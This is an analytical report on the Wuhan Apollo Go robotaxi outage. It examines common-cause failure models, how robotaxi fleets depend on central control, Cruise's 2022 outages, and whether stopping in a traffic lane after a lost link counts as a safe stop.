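In the beta-factor model, a shared event always stops every unit, so the model can't represent what happened in Wuhan, where about 100 cars stopped out of a fleet of more than 1,000. Rausand calls this kind of failure partial, or non-lethal.

The binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, does. Shocks arrive at random at an average rate ν, and each shock makes every unit fail with probability p, independently of the other units. A unit's total failure rate is then

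λ = λᵢ + pν,

where λᵢ is the rate of failures from causes inside the unit.

Rausand and Lundteigen apply the model to a three-channel safety system that works as long as one channel does. Shocks arrive about once every 100,000 hours, and each channel has a 20% chance of failing in a shock, so all three fail in 0.8% of shocks. Three independent failures at the same time are even rarer, and shocks that disable all three channels account for about 94% of the probability that the system is unavailable when needed.

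For Wuhan, p, the chance that the shock stopped any given car, should be calculated from the number of cars in service, which is unknown. If all 1,000 cars were in service, the 100 that stopped give p = 0.1, and repeated shocks of the same strength would usually stop between 80 and 120 cars. If 200 were in service, p was about 0.5, and if 110 were, it was about 0.9. Without the number in service, we can't tell from the count of stopped cars whether the shock was mild or severe.

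The table compares the two models for 1,000 cars running around the clock. In every row, each car stalls about 8.8 times a year.

| Shared fraction of stalls | Single-car stalls per day, whole fleet | Beta-factor model: average time between stops of all 1,000 cars | Shock model with p = 0.1: average time between stops of about 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | No shared stops | No shared stops |
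| 0.1% | 24 | 114 years | 11 years |
| 1% | 23.8 | 11 years | 14 months |
| 10% | 21.6 | 14 months | 6 weeks |
| 30% | 16.8 | 4.6 months | 2 weeks |

For the same shared fraction, a shock that stops a tenth of the fleet has to happen ten times as often as one that stops the whole fleet. A partial stop is reassuring only if partial stops are also rare, and the public record is too short to show whether they are. Apollo Go had operated in Wuhan for nearly four years before the outage. One mass stop in that time suggests an average interval of about four years, but it is statistically compatible with a true average of anything from eight months to 150 years. The early years are also weaker evidence because the fleet was smaller then.

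The model is also hard to apply. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that estimating how often shocks arrive requires a record of all of them, including those in which nothing failed. For Apollo Go, that would mean recording every brief loss of service that the cars drove through without stopping. Baidu may have such records, but outsiders see only the shocks that block roads. The nuclear industry has tried to overcome a similar shortage of data through an international exchange of common-cause failure records, which began in 1994.

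The shock model may also misdescribe the Wuhan outage, because it assumes that every car has the same chance of stopping. If 100 cars used one server and the rest used others, a failure of that server would stop all 100 and no others. Rausand calls such a set a common cause component group. The beta-factor model would work well within that group, but it would be a mistake to treat the whole fleet as the group.

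Either version would produce about 100 stopped cars, but they imply different risks from the next fault. If the cars were already in groups, the grouping limited the damage, as dividing a fleet into cells is meant to do. If every car was exposed, the fault may have stopped only those that needed a reply from the back end during a short interruption, and a longer one could have stopped the whole fleet.

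### Why a good average says little about this risk

Gasgoo reported Robin Li's claim of a tenfold safety advantage over human drivers. Even if the claim is correct, we can infer almost nothing from it about the chance of another mass stop, because an average over all cars and hours doesn't show whether failures happened together.

With no shared failures, the illustrative fleet averages one stall an hour, with a standard deviation of about one. If 10% of stalls come from failures that stop all the cars at once, the average is still one an hour, but the standard deviation is about ten. Nearly every hour looks the same in both cases. The larger standard deviation comes from the one hour in 10,000, on average, when all the cars stop.

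A year without a total stop is also weak evidence of safety. The fleet has a 42% chance of such a year if the shared fraction is 10%, and a 92% chance if it is 1%. In those years, the fleet with the shared weakness has slightly fewer stalls than a fleet whose failures are all independent, because some of its expected stalls would occur only in a total stop. Someone comparing the two fleets on one year's figures could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

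Apollo Go has logged more than 350 million kilometres of automated driving, over 240 million of them fully driverless, according to FintecDaily's report on Baidu's second-quarter results. That is a large sample for faults that affect cars one at a time, such as a badly judged turn, but a much smaller one for faults in the back end. A thousand cars driving for an hour provide 1,000 car-hours of evidence about the cars but only one hour of evidence about the server they share.

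Safety records are also usually counts of crashes and injuries, and the police reported no injuries in Wuhan. Even in a count of every stall, the event would be hard to notice, because the illustrative fleet has 8,760 stalls a year and another 100 would raise the total by about 1%. If those 100 stalls were spread over a year, they would cause little disruption, because staff could deal with each one before the next.

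### Classifying the Wuhan outage

The stops were almost certainly a common-mode failure, whichever candidate cause is right. It is less clear how to classify what happened before and after them, and that classification determines which repairs would work.

A lost mobile network is the simplest case. The root cause would be outside both the cars and Baidu's servers, and the coupling would be the cars' shared network and their common rule to stop when they lost contact. Baidu would still share responsibility for the result, because it chose the network and the rule.

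A failed back-end service fits the Nuclear Energy Agency's definition, but some analysts would call it something else. According to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, nuclear risk analysts model most known dependencies explicitly and keep a separate common-cause analysis for the rest. A server that every car needs would be one of the explicitly modelled dependencies. *Study of common cause failures* sorts events into six classes, including "multiple functional unavailabilities", a label that suits cars that are in working order but cannot continue because a service they need is missing.

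The same event could also be called a cascade. ISO's definition of a cascading failure covers an element whose failure causes others to fail, even in a different system, so it would include a server failure that stops 100 cars. The choice of term depends on whether the server is counted as part of the system. If it is, the failure spreads from the server to the cars, whereas if the system is only the cars, they all fail from one outside cause. Counting only the cars is more useful for Wuhan, because the question is why so many stopped together and no car seems to have caused another to stop.

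If Baidu sent out a faulty map or software version, each car would have carried its own copy of the fault. This would be a common-mode failure with no single point of failure on the road. Backup servers or a second mobile connection would not have prevented it.

If a mistaken command stopped the cars, each car worked properly by obeying it. But NASA's 2002 definition, which Rausand and Lundteigen also quote, includes components in an "unavailable state" as well as failed ones. The cars were unavailable because of one shared cause, so the label still applies, as it would if operators had deliberately stopped them as a precaution.

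An overload of the back end could also have started the outage and caused the common-mode failure of the cars. The rate of shocks would then depend on the size of the fleet, so years of trouble-free service with a few hundred cars would give little assurance about a thousand. This is another reason to be careful with Apollo Go's past record.

An outage is hardest to classify when a network fault starts it and an overload prolongs it. Suppose the cars lost contact at about 20:45 and the connection came back ten minutes later. By then 100 cars were standing in traffic, their passengers were all calling the same support desk, and each car may have needed a person to check it before it could move. The network fault would explain how many cars stopped, and the overload would explain why some passengers waited nearly two hours. Hiring more agents would have shortened the waits, but the cars would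 still have stopped. A more reliable connection might have prevented the stops without making the support desk better prepared for the next shared fault.

This mixed case could also turn into a cascade. A car still driving might meet roadworks, ask for remote help, get no answer because the staff were busy with the first 100 cars, and then stop and add its own request to the queue. Cars trying to reconnect at once could also overload a server that had just recovered. Later stops would then be consequences of earlier ones, so they would no longer fit Smith and Watson's definition.

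The cars' stop times would distinguish between these possibilities. In a pure common-mode failure, nearly all the cars would stop in one burst, whereas in a cascade through the support desk, more cars would keep stopping through the evening. The two stops with usable times fit a burst better, but two cars out of about 100 are too few to show whether others stopped later.

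## Central control: what the vehicles share

A shared fault can stop a car only if the car needs the faulty part to keep moving. Commentators have called Apollo Go's fleet centrally managed, a term that covers several arrangements that differ greatly in what a car can do once its connection fails. A car that relies on a server only to assign its next passenger can finish the current trip without it, but a car steered from a control room would have no driver.

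Some of the best public descriptions of these arrangements are letters that seven companies sent to US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the letter from Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. The others came from Waymo, Zoox, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and May Mobility.

### Five kinds of central control

Central dispatch is the loosest kind of central control. A server matches cars with passengers and may choose the route, much as ride-hailing apps do for human drivers. If the link to the server fails, a car that already has its destination and a stored map can complete its trip but cannot get a new one.

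In central monitoring, the cars report their position, speed and faults, and staff or software watch for trouble. Losing the link does not affect how a car drives, but the operator can no longer tell whether the car has crashed. Companies differ in how closely they watch. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its staff monitor the fleet. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle and only respond to requests from the cars.

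In remote assistance, a person advises the car. At an unusual road closure, for example, the car sends a request with its camera view, and the person suggests a path or approves the one the car proposes. The car checks the path against its own sensors and can reject it. Without a link, it can still drive wherever it does not need help. Aurora's rule is that an unanswered request should not affect safety, so its lorry might pull off the motorway if no one replies.

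Advice can still be decisive. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the letters, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

Remote driving needs a continuous link. The remote driver watches live video and sends steering and braking commands back, so a slow connection has the same effect as slow reactions. At 72 km/h a car covers 20 metres a second, so it travels six metres during a 300-millisecond delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that this much delay can make remote driving dangerous. Neumeier (2019) took measurements over about 5,200 km of driving and found that mobile networks could support remote driving but varied too much to do so at all times. If the link breaks, either the car's own system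 takes over or the car has to brake. In a project at the Technical University of Munich, the car automatically slowed to a standstill, according to Computer & Automation's *Remote controlled driving*.

A car that needs central permission to keep moving drives itself, but only while it is in contact with the back end. Engineers can build this with a timer that restarts whenever a message arrives from the back end. If the timer runs out, the car begins to stop, even if its sensors, computer and brakes all work. Motional, a US robotaxi company, told Markey that it brings a car to a safe state when connectivity fails, both "out of an abundance of caution" and to keep track of its fleet.

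The length of the timer determines how many cars a short fault can stop. A three-minute server fault would stop every car that relied on that server if the limit were ten seconds, but none if it were five minutes. A longer limit also lets a car with a sick passenger drive further without anyone at the company knowing. At 72 km/h, a car travels 200 metres in ten seconds and six kilometres in five minutes.

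One fleet can use all of these arrangements, and a car's dependence on them changes during a trip. A taxi may need no human help on a clear expressway, then need a remote driver ten minutes later at roadworks.

### Which losses should stop a car

Robotaxis also share dependencies that are less obvious than a network or a server. The table lists the main shared dependencies, with a judgement on whether losing each one justifies stopping a car carrying a passenger.

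| Shared dependency | What the cars get from it | Should its loss stop a car already under way? |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile network | The link to the back end | Not at once. The car should drive through short gaps and end the trip if the gap lasts |
| Cloud services | Monitoring, answers to requests, any permission to continue | As for the network, since the car may be unable to tell the two losses apart |
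| Dispatch | Passengers and destinations | No. The car can finish its trip and then park |
| Maps | Lanes, junctions and speed limits | No, if the car has a stored copy. A map known to be wrong is a reason to avoid the affected roads |
| Software version | The car's driving behaviour | No, if only the update server is down. A dangerous bug may justify ending trips, preferably a few cars at a time |
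| Logins and security certificates | Proof that the car and the server are genuine | No. The car should refuse commands it cannot verify and take no new passengers |
| Control-room staff | Advice, remote driving and help for passengers | Only if the car needs help at that moment |

None of these losses should take away a car's ability to steer and brake. The argument for stopping is that, later in the trip, a car with no link could not report a collision, and the operator could not redirect it if the police closed a road. Those are good reasons to end the trip within minutes, but not to stop in a fast lane.

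An error in shared maps or software is more dangerous than an unavailable server. Apollo Go supplies the cars for a taxi service that the Swiss bus company PostBus plans to run in eastern Switzerland. According to PostBus' *AmiGo granted FEDRO permit and begins hands-free testing with safety drivers* (2026), human drivers first had to map the service area metre by metre. If every car uses the resulting map, an error in it reaches every car, and a perfect mobile connection spreads it faster.

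A shared certificate, which is a digital identity document with an expiry date, is an easily overlooked point of failure. May Mobility told Markey that anything communicating with its vehicles must pass a certificate check in both directions. If a fleet-wide certificate expires, cars and servers will be unable to connect even though the network and the servers are working. Nothing suggests that this happened in Wuhan, but from the road it would look like a server fault.

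### What Apollo Go's cars decide for themselves

Onboard computers normally drive Apollo Go's cars, but people in a control room can take over the steering when necessary. Baidu announced this remote driving in a press release on PR Newswire (2020). An operator takes over when the user or the system switches the car to "parallel driving mode". Baidu expected the car to handle most road conditions itself, so one operator could look after several vehicles.

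Other reports also describe remote control of Baidu's cars. Che reported in the South China Morning Post that Beijing had licensed five Apollo cars for tests without a safety driver on board, and that remote safety drivers could control each car over 5G. The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing* describes Baidu's base in Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing, where "cloud safety drivers" can control cars from pods with several screens and a steering wheel.

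The most useful independent account is *Comparing Robotaxis*, by Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who rode in Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan and Waymo's in San Francisco in early 2025. Smith reports that when an Apollo Go car needs help, a remote driver in Baidu's Wuhan support centre steers, brakes and accelerates it using controls like those in a car. Smith could not tell for certain when this was happening but suspected it several times, when the car drove more assertively and the steering wheel moved more gradually. Once, the car got stuck between two merging streams of traffic on an expressway, and Smith thinks a remote driver rescued it.

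The evidence for on-board driving comes mostly from Baidu and its partners. The Apollo Go entry in *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a collection of AI projects from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists the car's chips at more than 1,200 trillion operations a second and calls the computer the car's "brain". PostBus' *This is the technology behind AmiGo* says that on-board computers process all the sensor data and make the driving decisions, so the system works even in tunnels and underground garages. The Swiss AmiGo cars are Baidu's sixth-generation RT6 model, according to PostBus' *What is AmiGo?*, and Smith found sixth-generation cars in service in Wuhan alongside the older fifth generation.

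PostBus is a customer promoting a service that still had safety drivers in the cars in 2026, and its settings may differ from Wuhan's. Many tunnels have mobile coverage, so driving through one does not prove that a car can operate without a connection. PostBus also says its cars will always be connected to a control centre. The two statements are compatible if the cars can operate through a short gap in contact but not a long one.

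None of these accounts explains what an Apollo Go car does when the link stays down. Baidu Apollo's *Apollo Automotive Robot* advertises a six-layer strategy for reaching a minimal risk condition but does not describe the layers. It also lists "network redundancy" and "5G redundancy" among ten layers of protection. If the Wuhan cars had a second 5G connection through a different mobile operator, a fault at one operator should not have stopped them. That would make a server fault more likely, since a second connection does not help if both connections lead to the same server and that server fails.

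ITU's entry lists a probability of system failure below 10⁻⁸ but does not specify whether that is per hour, per kilometre or per trip. The figure appears to refer to the systems inside one car. Even if it is correct for the car, it would not include the chance that the back end fails.

Smith did not know what would happen if a remote driver failed to respond. Smith argued that Level 3 would arguably be a better label than Level 4 if the car could end up in an unreasonably dangerous position while waiting. Smith raised the same doubt about a Waymo car that pauses in an active traffic lane, as many Apollo Go cars later did in Wuhan.

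### Does the cloud make the final decisions?

The day after the outage, the software developer Ruohang Feng, in *When AI Gets the Power to Gridlock a City*, contrasted cars that drive themselves entirely with on-board computers with fleets controlled from the cloud. Feng inferred that Apollo Go seemed closer to cloud control, in which "perhaps even some driving decisions" need real-time communication, mainly because cars with enough computing power of their own should not all stop together. Feng added that a company might prefer cloud control because on-board computers are expensive.

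The simultaneous stop shows that the cars shared something, but not that a server was driving them. Motional's cars do all their own driving, and the company says they would also stop if they lost contact. The cost argument is also weak, because Baidu had already paid for powerful on-board computers, at least in the sixth-generation cars.

Cloud driving would also be hard to sustain. If a server made the steering and braking decisions, every weak spot in mobile coverage would leave a moving car with nothing controlling it. Neumeier found that networks vary widely, so a fleet providing hundreds of thousands of rides a week would have stalled constantly, and passengers would have noticed long before March 2026.

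One document does support Feng's suggestion. Mobile World Live's *Apollo Go robotaxis give travel experiences a lift*, a press release written from the mobile network industry's point of view, says each car uploads all its sensor data in real time to a "decision-making platform", which "then enables autonomous driving". Taken literally, this means the driving decisions happen outside the car.

The release's own figures make that reading implausible. It gives each car 12 4K cameras and 8 lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) and an upload of 100 GB a day. Over a 12-hour working day, that is an average of

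100 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 43,200 seconds ≈ 19 megabits per second,

or about enough for one compressed 4K video stream. It cannot carry live video from 12 such cameras as well as the lidar data. The release also puts the bandwidth for real-time transfer at close to 100 megabits per second. At that speed, a car would use up its 100 GB in about two hours and 13 minutes. Those figures fit a car that streams video at full quality only some of the time, for example when a remote driver takes over. They do not fit a car that a server drives all day.

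The word "cloud" may have added to the confusion. Baidu calls a person who operates a car remotely with a steering wheel a "cloud safety driver", so a statement that the cloud can take control of a car may refer to a person in Wuhan. The press release describes "remote safety officers" who can take over at any moment.

The events of 31 March are consistent with cars that drive themselves but need central permission, though they do not prove this design. Wang reported that Lu's car left the main carriageway after its SOS system responded. If that is correct, a remote driver may have steered the car, which would mean its link was working again by then.

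Feng's suggestion is therefore probably wrong about steering and braking, but a weaker version of it may be right. Apollo Go's back end may have controlled whether a car could continue, even though it did not choose the car's path. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and a faulty map or software release could have caused the outage without such control. If the back end did have this control, adding computing power to the cars would not have prevented the outage. Baidu would have had to change the rule that gave the back end control or make the back end more reliable.

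### How other operators compare

All the companies in the table say their cars drive themselves most of the time. They differ in how much control they give remote staff and how much they disclose about lost connections. All the entries except Apollo Go's come from the companies' letters to Markey.

| Operator | What remote staff can do | What happens if the link is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Go | Steer, brake and accelerate | Baidu advertises a six-layer strategy without details |
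| Waymo | Advise; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph (3 km/h) | The car can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over |
| Zoox | Advise | The car can operate without the link and pull over on its own |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | The car moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | The car comes to a safe state |
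| Aurora (lorries) | Advise | Plans for network disruption aim to keep the service running |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, or drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | Not described |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | Not described |

Like Baidu, the Chinese company WeRide uses remote driving, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. Waymo told Markey that it avoids remote driving because delay affects remote driving much more than remote advice. Tesla treats remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and they do so to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

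That ability would have been useful on Wuhan's ring roads, as would Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder, which Waymo had used only in training as of February 2026. But both need a working connection, so they can help when a car's software can't handle a situation, but not when the car stopped because it lost contact, unless the connection returns.

Stopping after a lost link is therefore common practice. Markey's office takes this as proof that the cars rely on timely information from remote staff. The companies reply that the cars can drive safely without that information, and Motional says it stops its cars as a precaution. These positions are closer than they sound, because a car that must stop when it loses contact does not need the link to steer, but the taxi service needs it to operate. The service's dependence on the link is enough to cause a mass stop.

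The letters also describe how the systems are designed, not how they performed in tests. All seven companies wrote them before the Wuhan outage (Tesla's is dated 26 March, five days earlier). Markey's questions focused on staff and delays, not on what would happen if a whole fleet lost contact at once.

The companies' backup arrangements mostly protect against the loss of a control room. Waymo has four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and automatically transfers work between them if one goes down. Zoox can also move work between centres. This would help with a fire or a local power cut, but the letters give few details about backups for the servers.

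### Cruise's outages in 2022

A lost server connection can disable a fleet's backups as well as its cars, as happened to Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, in San Francisco in 2022. According to *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*, Cruise lost touch with its entire fleet for 20 minutes on 18 May, when employees could neither control the cars remotely nor contact the passengers. Twitter users recorded similar incidents on 21 and 24 June.

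The 28 June outage lasted 90 minutes. At least a dozen of the nearly 60 cars affected stalled in one intersection, where they blocked traffic lanes and pedestrian crossings and held up a street sweeper. Employees could not steer the cars remotely and had to drive them back to the depot in person.

The only reported cause is the lost contact with Cruise's servers, and the account does not mention a standby server. It does show that the people who were supposed to help depended on the same connection as the cars. Remote control was a sensible backup for a car that could not get round an obstacle, but it failed at the same time as the service it was meant to support. On 18 May the passengers' line to the company failed too. Apollo Go did slightly better, since at least one emergency call from a stopped car got through within seconds.

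Cruise's fleet was much smaller and operated in easier conditions. Its permit to charge fares, the first for robotaxis in the city, covered 30 cars between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 mph (48 km/h) and in clear weather. Cruise obtained it on 2 June, two weeks after losing contact with the whole fleet. About twice as many cars as the permit covered lost contact on 28 June, so some must have been testing or doing other unpaid driving. A car that stops at a city junction late at night is a nuisance and could delay an ambulance, but traffic is less likely to hit it at speed than a car stopped on an elevated expressway.

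Cruise continued its service after the outages. But in October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work.

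## The safe stop: why it works for one vehicle and fails for a hundred

Stopping when the link to the back end fails is a sensible precaution for one car on an ordinary street. In Wuhan, the stationary cars became the main danger. Whether stopping there was ever safe depends partly on what counts as a minimal risk condition.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE's J3016, which sets out the levels of driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state. A person or the driving system may stop the car this way to reduce crash risk when a trip cannot or should not continue. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard for the manoeuvres that end in such a stop, uses the same definition.

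The definition of a minimal risk condition requires the stop to reduce the risk of a crash, but not to any particular level. It mentions no other harm, so a car that blocks an ambulance can still meet it. The definition also covers one vehicle on one trip, so it leaves out what other cars are doing.

Under the ISO standard, the car should aim for the safest stop it can achieve, not the quickest, and may break traffic rules to do so, for example by stopping in a lane. Kröger and Brettin (2026) note in *Automated vehicles* that once the manoeuvre starts, the standard always requires a person's involvement before the car returns to normal driving, whereas EU rules let the car's own checks confirm that the cause has gone. Under the ISO rule, a loss of contact just long enough to trigger the stop immobilises the car until a person deals with it, even if the link returns seconds later.

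ISO distinguishes this manoeuvre from a "failure mitigation strategy", in which the vehicle stops itself because a fault has disabled the driving system. The two can look identical from the road, but a lost link alone does not disable the driving system.

Experts disagree about whether stopping in a traffic lane should count as a safe stop. J3016 (SAE International, 2016) gives the example of a Level 4 car that has a fault, switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. Smith, the legal scholar who rode in Apollo Go's cars, proposed a stricter definition in an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022). He separates the condition a car can attain from the condition we should expect of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is the best any driving system could do, so it meets both tests. If a collision with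 a deer destroys the sensors the car needs to find the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the driving system has still failed, because the rest of the car could have reached the shoulder.

Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that without such a minimum, the definition of Level 4 becomes circular. A system that can only stop in its lane would always achieve its own minimal risk condition, and would qualify as Level 4 because of its limitations. A robotaxi with working wheels and sensors that stops in the fast lane of a passable road fails his test. According to Smith, J3016 does not include this test, and the term "minimal risk condition" may soon change to "mitigated risk condition".

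### Failing by stopping and failing with function left

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte et al., 2021) distinguishes fail-safe systems, which stop doing their job and move to a defined condition, from fail-degraded systems, which continue to do their job at reduced performance. Both must remain in a safe state, meaning one without unreasonable risk. A lift that detects a fault is fail-degraded if it creeps to the next floor and opens its doors instead of halting between floors.

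Stopping is therefore not enough to make a car fail-safe. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, stress that a minimal risk condition can still carry more risk than people accept. In Stolte's terms, a car that stops in such a condition is fail-unsafe, even if it stopped exactly as programmed.

Designers can give a car several degrees of response to a fault. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) describes five modes: normal driving, a detour, a comfort stop, a safe stop and an emergency stop. The system chooses a mode based on how much of it still works. A lost link leaves nearly all of the car's driving functions intact, so under this approach it should lead to one of the milder responses.

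### Five responses to a lost link

The table covers the case where only the link has failed and the car is somewhere it can normally drive by itself.

| Response | What the car needs on board | What can go wrong | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once in the lane | Brakes, enough steering to stay in the lane, and hazard lights | Another vehicle hits it from behind; it blocks the lane until someone moves it | Drivers behind and the passengers |
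| Pull onto the shoulder | The above, plus a clear view to the side and rear and the ability to change lanes | A collision while changing lanes; no shoulder, or no space on it | Drivers in the lanes it crosses, then the passengers |
| Leave the fast road | Normal driving ability and a stored map with exits and stopping places | An obstacle on the way that needs remote help; a blocked slip road | Other road users until it stops, then people on the street where it parks |
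| Finish the trip | Normal driving ability, a stored map and the destination | Nobody can help if the car gets stuck or the passenger falls ill; crowded drop-off points | The passenger, and other road users for the rest of the trip |
| Continue for a limited time | Normal driving ability, a timer and another response for when it runs out | The company cannot warn or redirect the car; a long fault only delays the stop | Everyone near the car until the timer runs out |

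An immediate stop in the lane needs the least equipment, but it carries some risk even in town. Brettin and colleagues had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and they report that, under their assumptions, this response could count as unsafe. The simulation covers only the braking, so standing in the road for hours adds further danger.

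Kröger and Brettin judge that pulling onto the shoulder usually carries the least risk on a motorway, but the car has to get there first. Smith noticed that Apollo Go's cars seemed to drive mostly in the left lane, which is the lane for faster traffic in China. On a three-lane road, a car in that lane would have to cross two others to reach the right-hand edge. Smith also never saw one exceed 72 km/h on roads with an 80 km/h limit, so it might be crossing in front of faster vehicles.

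Leaving the fast road doesn't take long. If exits are 2 km apart, a car at 72 km/h reaches the next one in at most 100 seconds. It then has to find a quiet street or car park, and traffic lights or a busy junction may delay it. Its stored map would need to include suitable places to stop, because it could no longer get one from a server.

Finishing the trip is the most convenient response for the passenger, but in a long outage it could cause a different kind of blockage. Smith found that Apollo Go's cars could pick up and apparently drop off passengers only at fixed points, some of them in active traffic lanes. If another vehicle occupied the point, the car waited, and several robotaxis queued at one popular place. Cars that finished their trips and received no further instructions could fill these points and stop the next cars from unloading.

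The last response works best combined with the others. A car might drive normally for two minutes in case the link returns, then leave the fast road, and stop on the shoulder or in the lane only if it can't get any further. This approach is consistent with China's draft safety standard, which requires a car to reach safety with its own systems.

This does not fully apply to a car that a remote driver is steering when the link fails. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a remote operator guiding a car through roadworks that its own system cannot handle. If the connection fails, the operator can't control the car, and its own system may be unable to finish the manoeuvre. J3016 does not resolve this case. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection, if necessary with a separate on-board system.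 Apollo Go uses remote drivers, so a few of the cars in Wuhan might have been in this position, but it is very unlikely that a hundred were at once.

### The case for stopping in the lane

A robotaxi that stops in its lane avoids making a manoeuvre that nobody can supervise. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) recounts how a Cruise car stopped after hitting a pedestrian in October 2023, then lost track of her and pulled to the side of the road, dragging her with it. If the car had stayed where it was, it would have blocked the lane but not dragged her.

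A car also can't always tell why it has lost contact. The cause may be a dead spot in the network, a failing computer or an attack. A cautious designer might therefore trust the car's other functions less after it loses contact. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, accepts stopping in the lane when a monitor detects a cyberattack that the car has no known way to counter.

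Engineers can also verify this response far more easily than the alternatives. To test a stop in the lane, they check that the car brakes smoothly, stays between the lines and remains stationary. For a stop on the shoulder, they must also account for lane changes, gaps in traffic, parked vehicles, debris and whether there is a shoulder at all. The published part of ISO's standard sets minimum requirements and tests for only two responses, a straight stop and a stop in the lane. The part on shoulder stops was still a draft when Kröger and Brettin wrote.

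The rule also makes liability clearer. A company whose car hits someone while driving out of contact would have to explain why it let the car continue, whereas a driver who runs into a stationary car with its hazard lights on will usually bear at least part of the blame. Stopping is also nearly always possible. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends that every car retain the ability to make a controlled stop in its path at all times, because every other response can fail partway.

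On slow roads, these arguments are decisive. *Minimal risk condition*, from the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, gives an immediate halt as a possible response for a low-speed urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar. Its example for a highway car with a minor sensor fault is a gentle stop on the hard shoulder.

### Objections on fast and elevated roads

A stationary taxi is more dangerous on a faster road, and the danger lasts as long as the taxi stands there. A driver in town at 50 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly (at 6 metres per second squared) stops in about 37 metres. On a ring road at 80 km/h, the same driver needs about 75 metres. If a lorry in front changes lanes and reveals a stationary taxi 50 metres ahead, the driver can stop in time at the lower speed but will hit the taxi at the higher one, unless there is space to swerve.

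An elevated road may have no hard shoulder to stop on, which is a reason to continue to an exit rather than stop in the lane. Kröger and Brettin suggest a stricter rule, that a car should not drive where a safe stop would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle the road. For Apollo Go, that could have meant staying off parts of the ring roads until the cars could leave them without help.

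Passengers also cannot simply get out. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), the second edition of the safety standard UL 4600, added a requirement that occupants be able to leave safely whenever they want. A vehicle stopped on an elevated road does not meet that requirement just because its doors open.

The argument about unsupervised manoeuvres is also weaker for a lost link than for other faults. A Level 4 car routinely changes lanes without supervision, and if it could do so safely just before losing contact, it can probably do so just after. A company that thinks otherwise is treating remote staff as part of the driving system, which would cast doubt on the Level 4 label. The Cruise accident involved a collision and a pedestrian the car had lost track of, and a lost link alone involves neither.

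The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium prefers that cars park outside the traffic lanes whenever possible. Its sample list of reasons to stop in the lane includes a broken axle, exhausted backup power, conflicting sensors, floods and gridlock, but not a lost link. The list isn't exhaustive, but in its examples a car stops in the lane because its own condition or the road's leaves no better option. Zhu Xichan likewise told Wang that the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside.

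It is much better to stop a car in the right place than to move it later. Kröger and Brettin warn that a remote operator could lose the connection partway through the move, that a faulty car could swerve into a worse position, and that sudden movement can confuse drivers who have got used to going round it. The choice of where to stop, made in the first two minutes, therefore largely determines how long the danger lasts.

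Stopping at once in the lane is justified when the car can't drive safely or the traffic is slow. It is hard to defend, even for a single car, as the standard response to a lost link on a fast road.

### From one stopped car to a hundred

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Guide for Highway Capacity and Operations Analysis* reproduces figures that can be used to estimate the effect on traffic. They give the share of a motorway's capacity that remains after an incident. On a road with three lanes in each direction, blocking one lane leaves 49% of the capacity in that direction. Drivers slow down and merge, so each of the two open lanes carries about a quarter less traffic than usual.

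Suppose a ring road can normally carry 6,000 vehicles an hour in one direction. The table applies the FHWA percentages to that capacity for moderate and light traffic. The traffic volumes are assumed, not measured in Wuhan.

| Position of the stopped cars | Capacity left | Vehicles per hour that can pass | Queue growth with 4,000 arriving per hour | Queue growth with 2,500 arriving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
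| On the shoulder | 99% | 5,940 | None | None |
| Blocking one lane | 49% | 2,940 | 1,060 per hour | None |
| Blocking two lanes | 17% | 1,020 | 2,980 per hour | 1,480 per hour |
| Blocking three lanes | 0% | 0 | 4,000 per hour | 2,500 per hour |

One car stopped on the shoulder reduces the road's capacity by 1%, and the same car in a lane reduces it by 51%. In light traffic, even the car in the lane causes no queue, but that means no queue slows the vehicles approaching it. In moderate traffic, the queue behind it grows by 1,060 vehicles an hour. If a crew removes the car after 20 minutes, about 350 vehicles are waiting, and the queue clears in about 11 more minutes. If the car stays for two hours, the queue reaches 2,120 vehicles, or nearly 6 km across three lanes at 8 metres per vehicle. Drivers reaching the back of the queue face the same danger of a rear-end collision, but several kilometres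 from the taxi.

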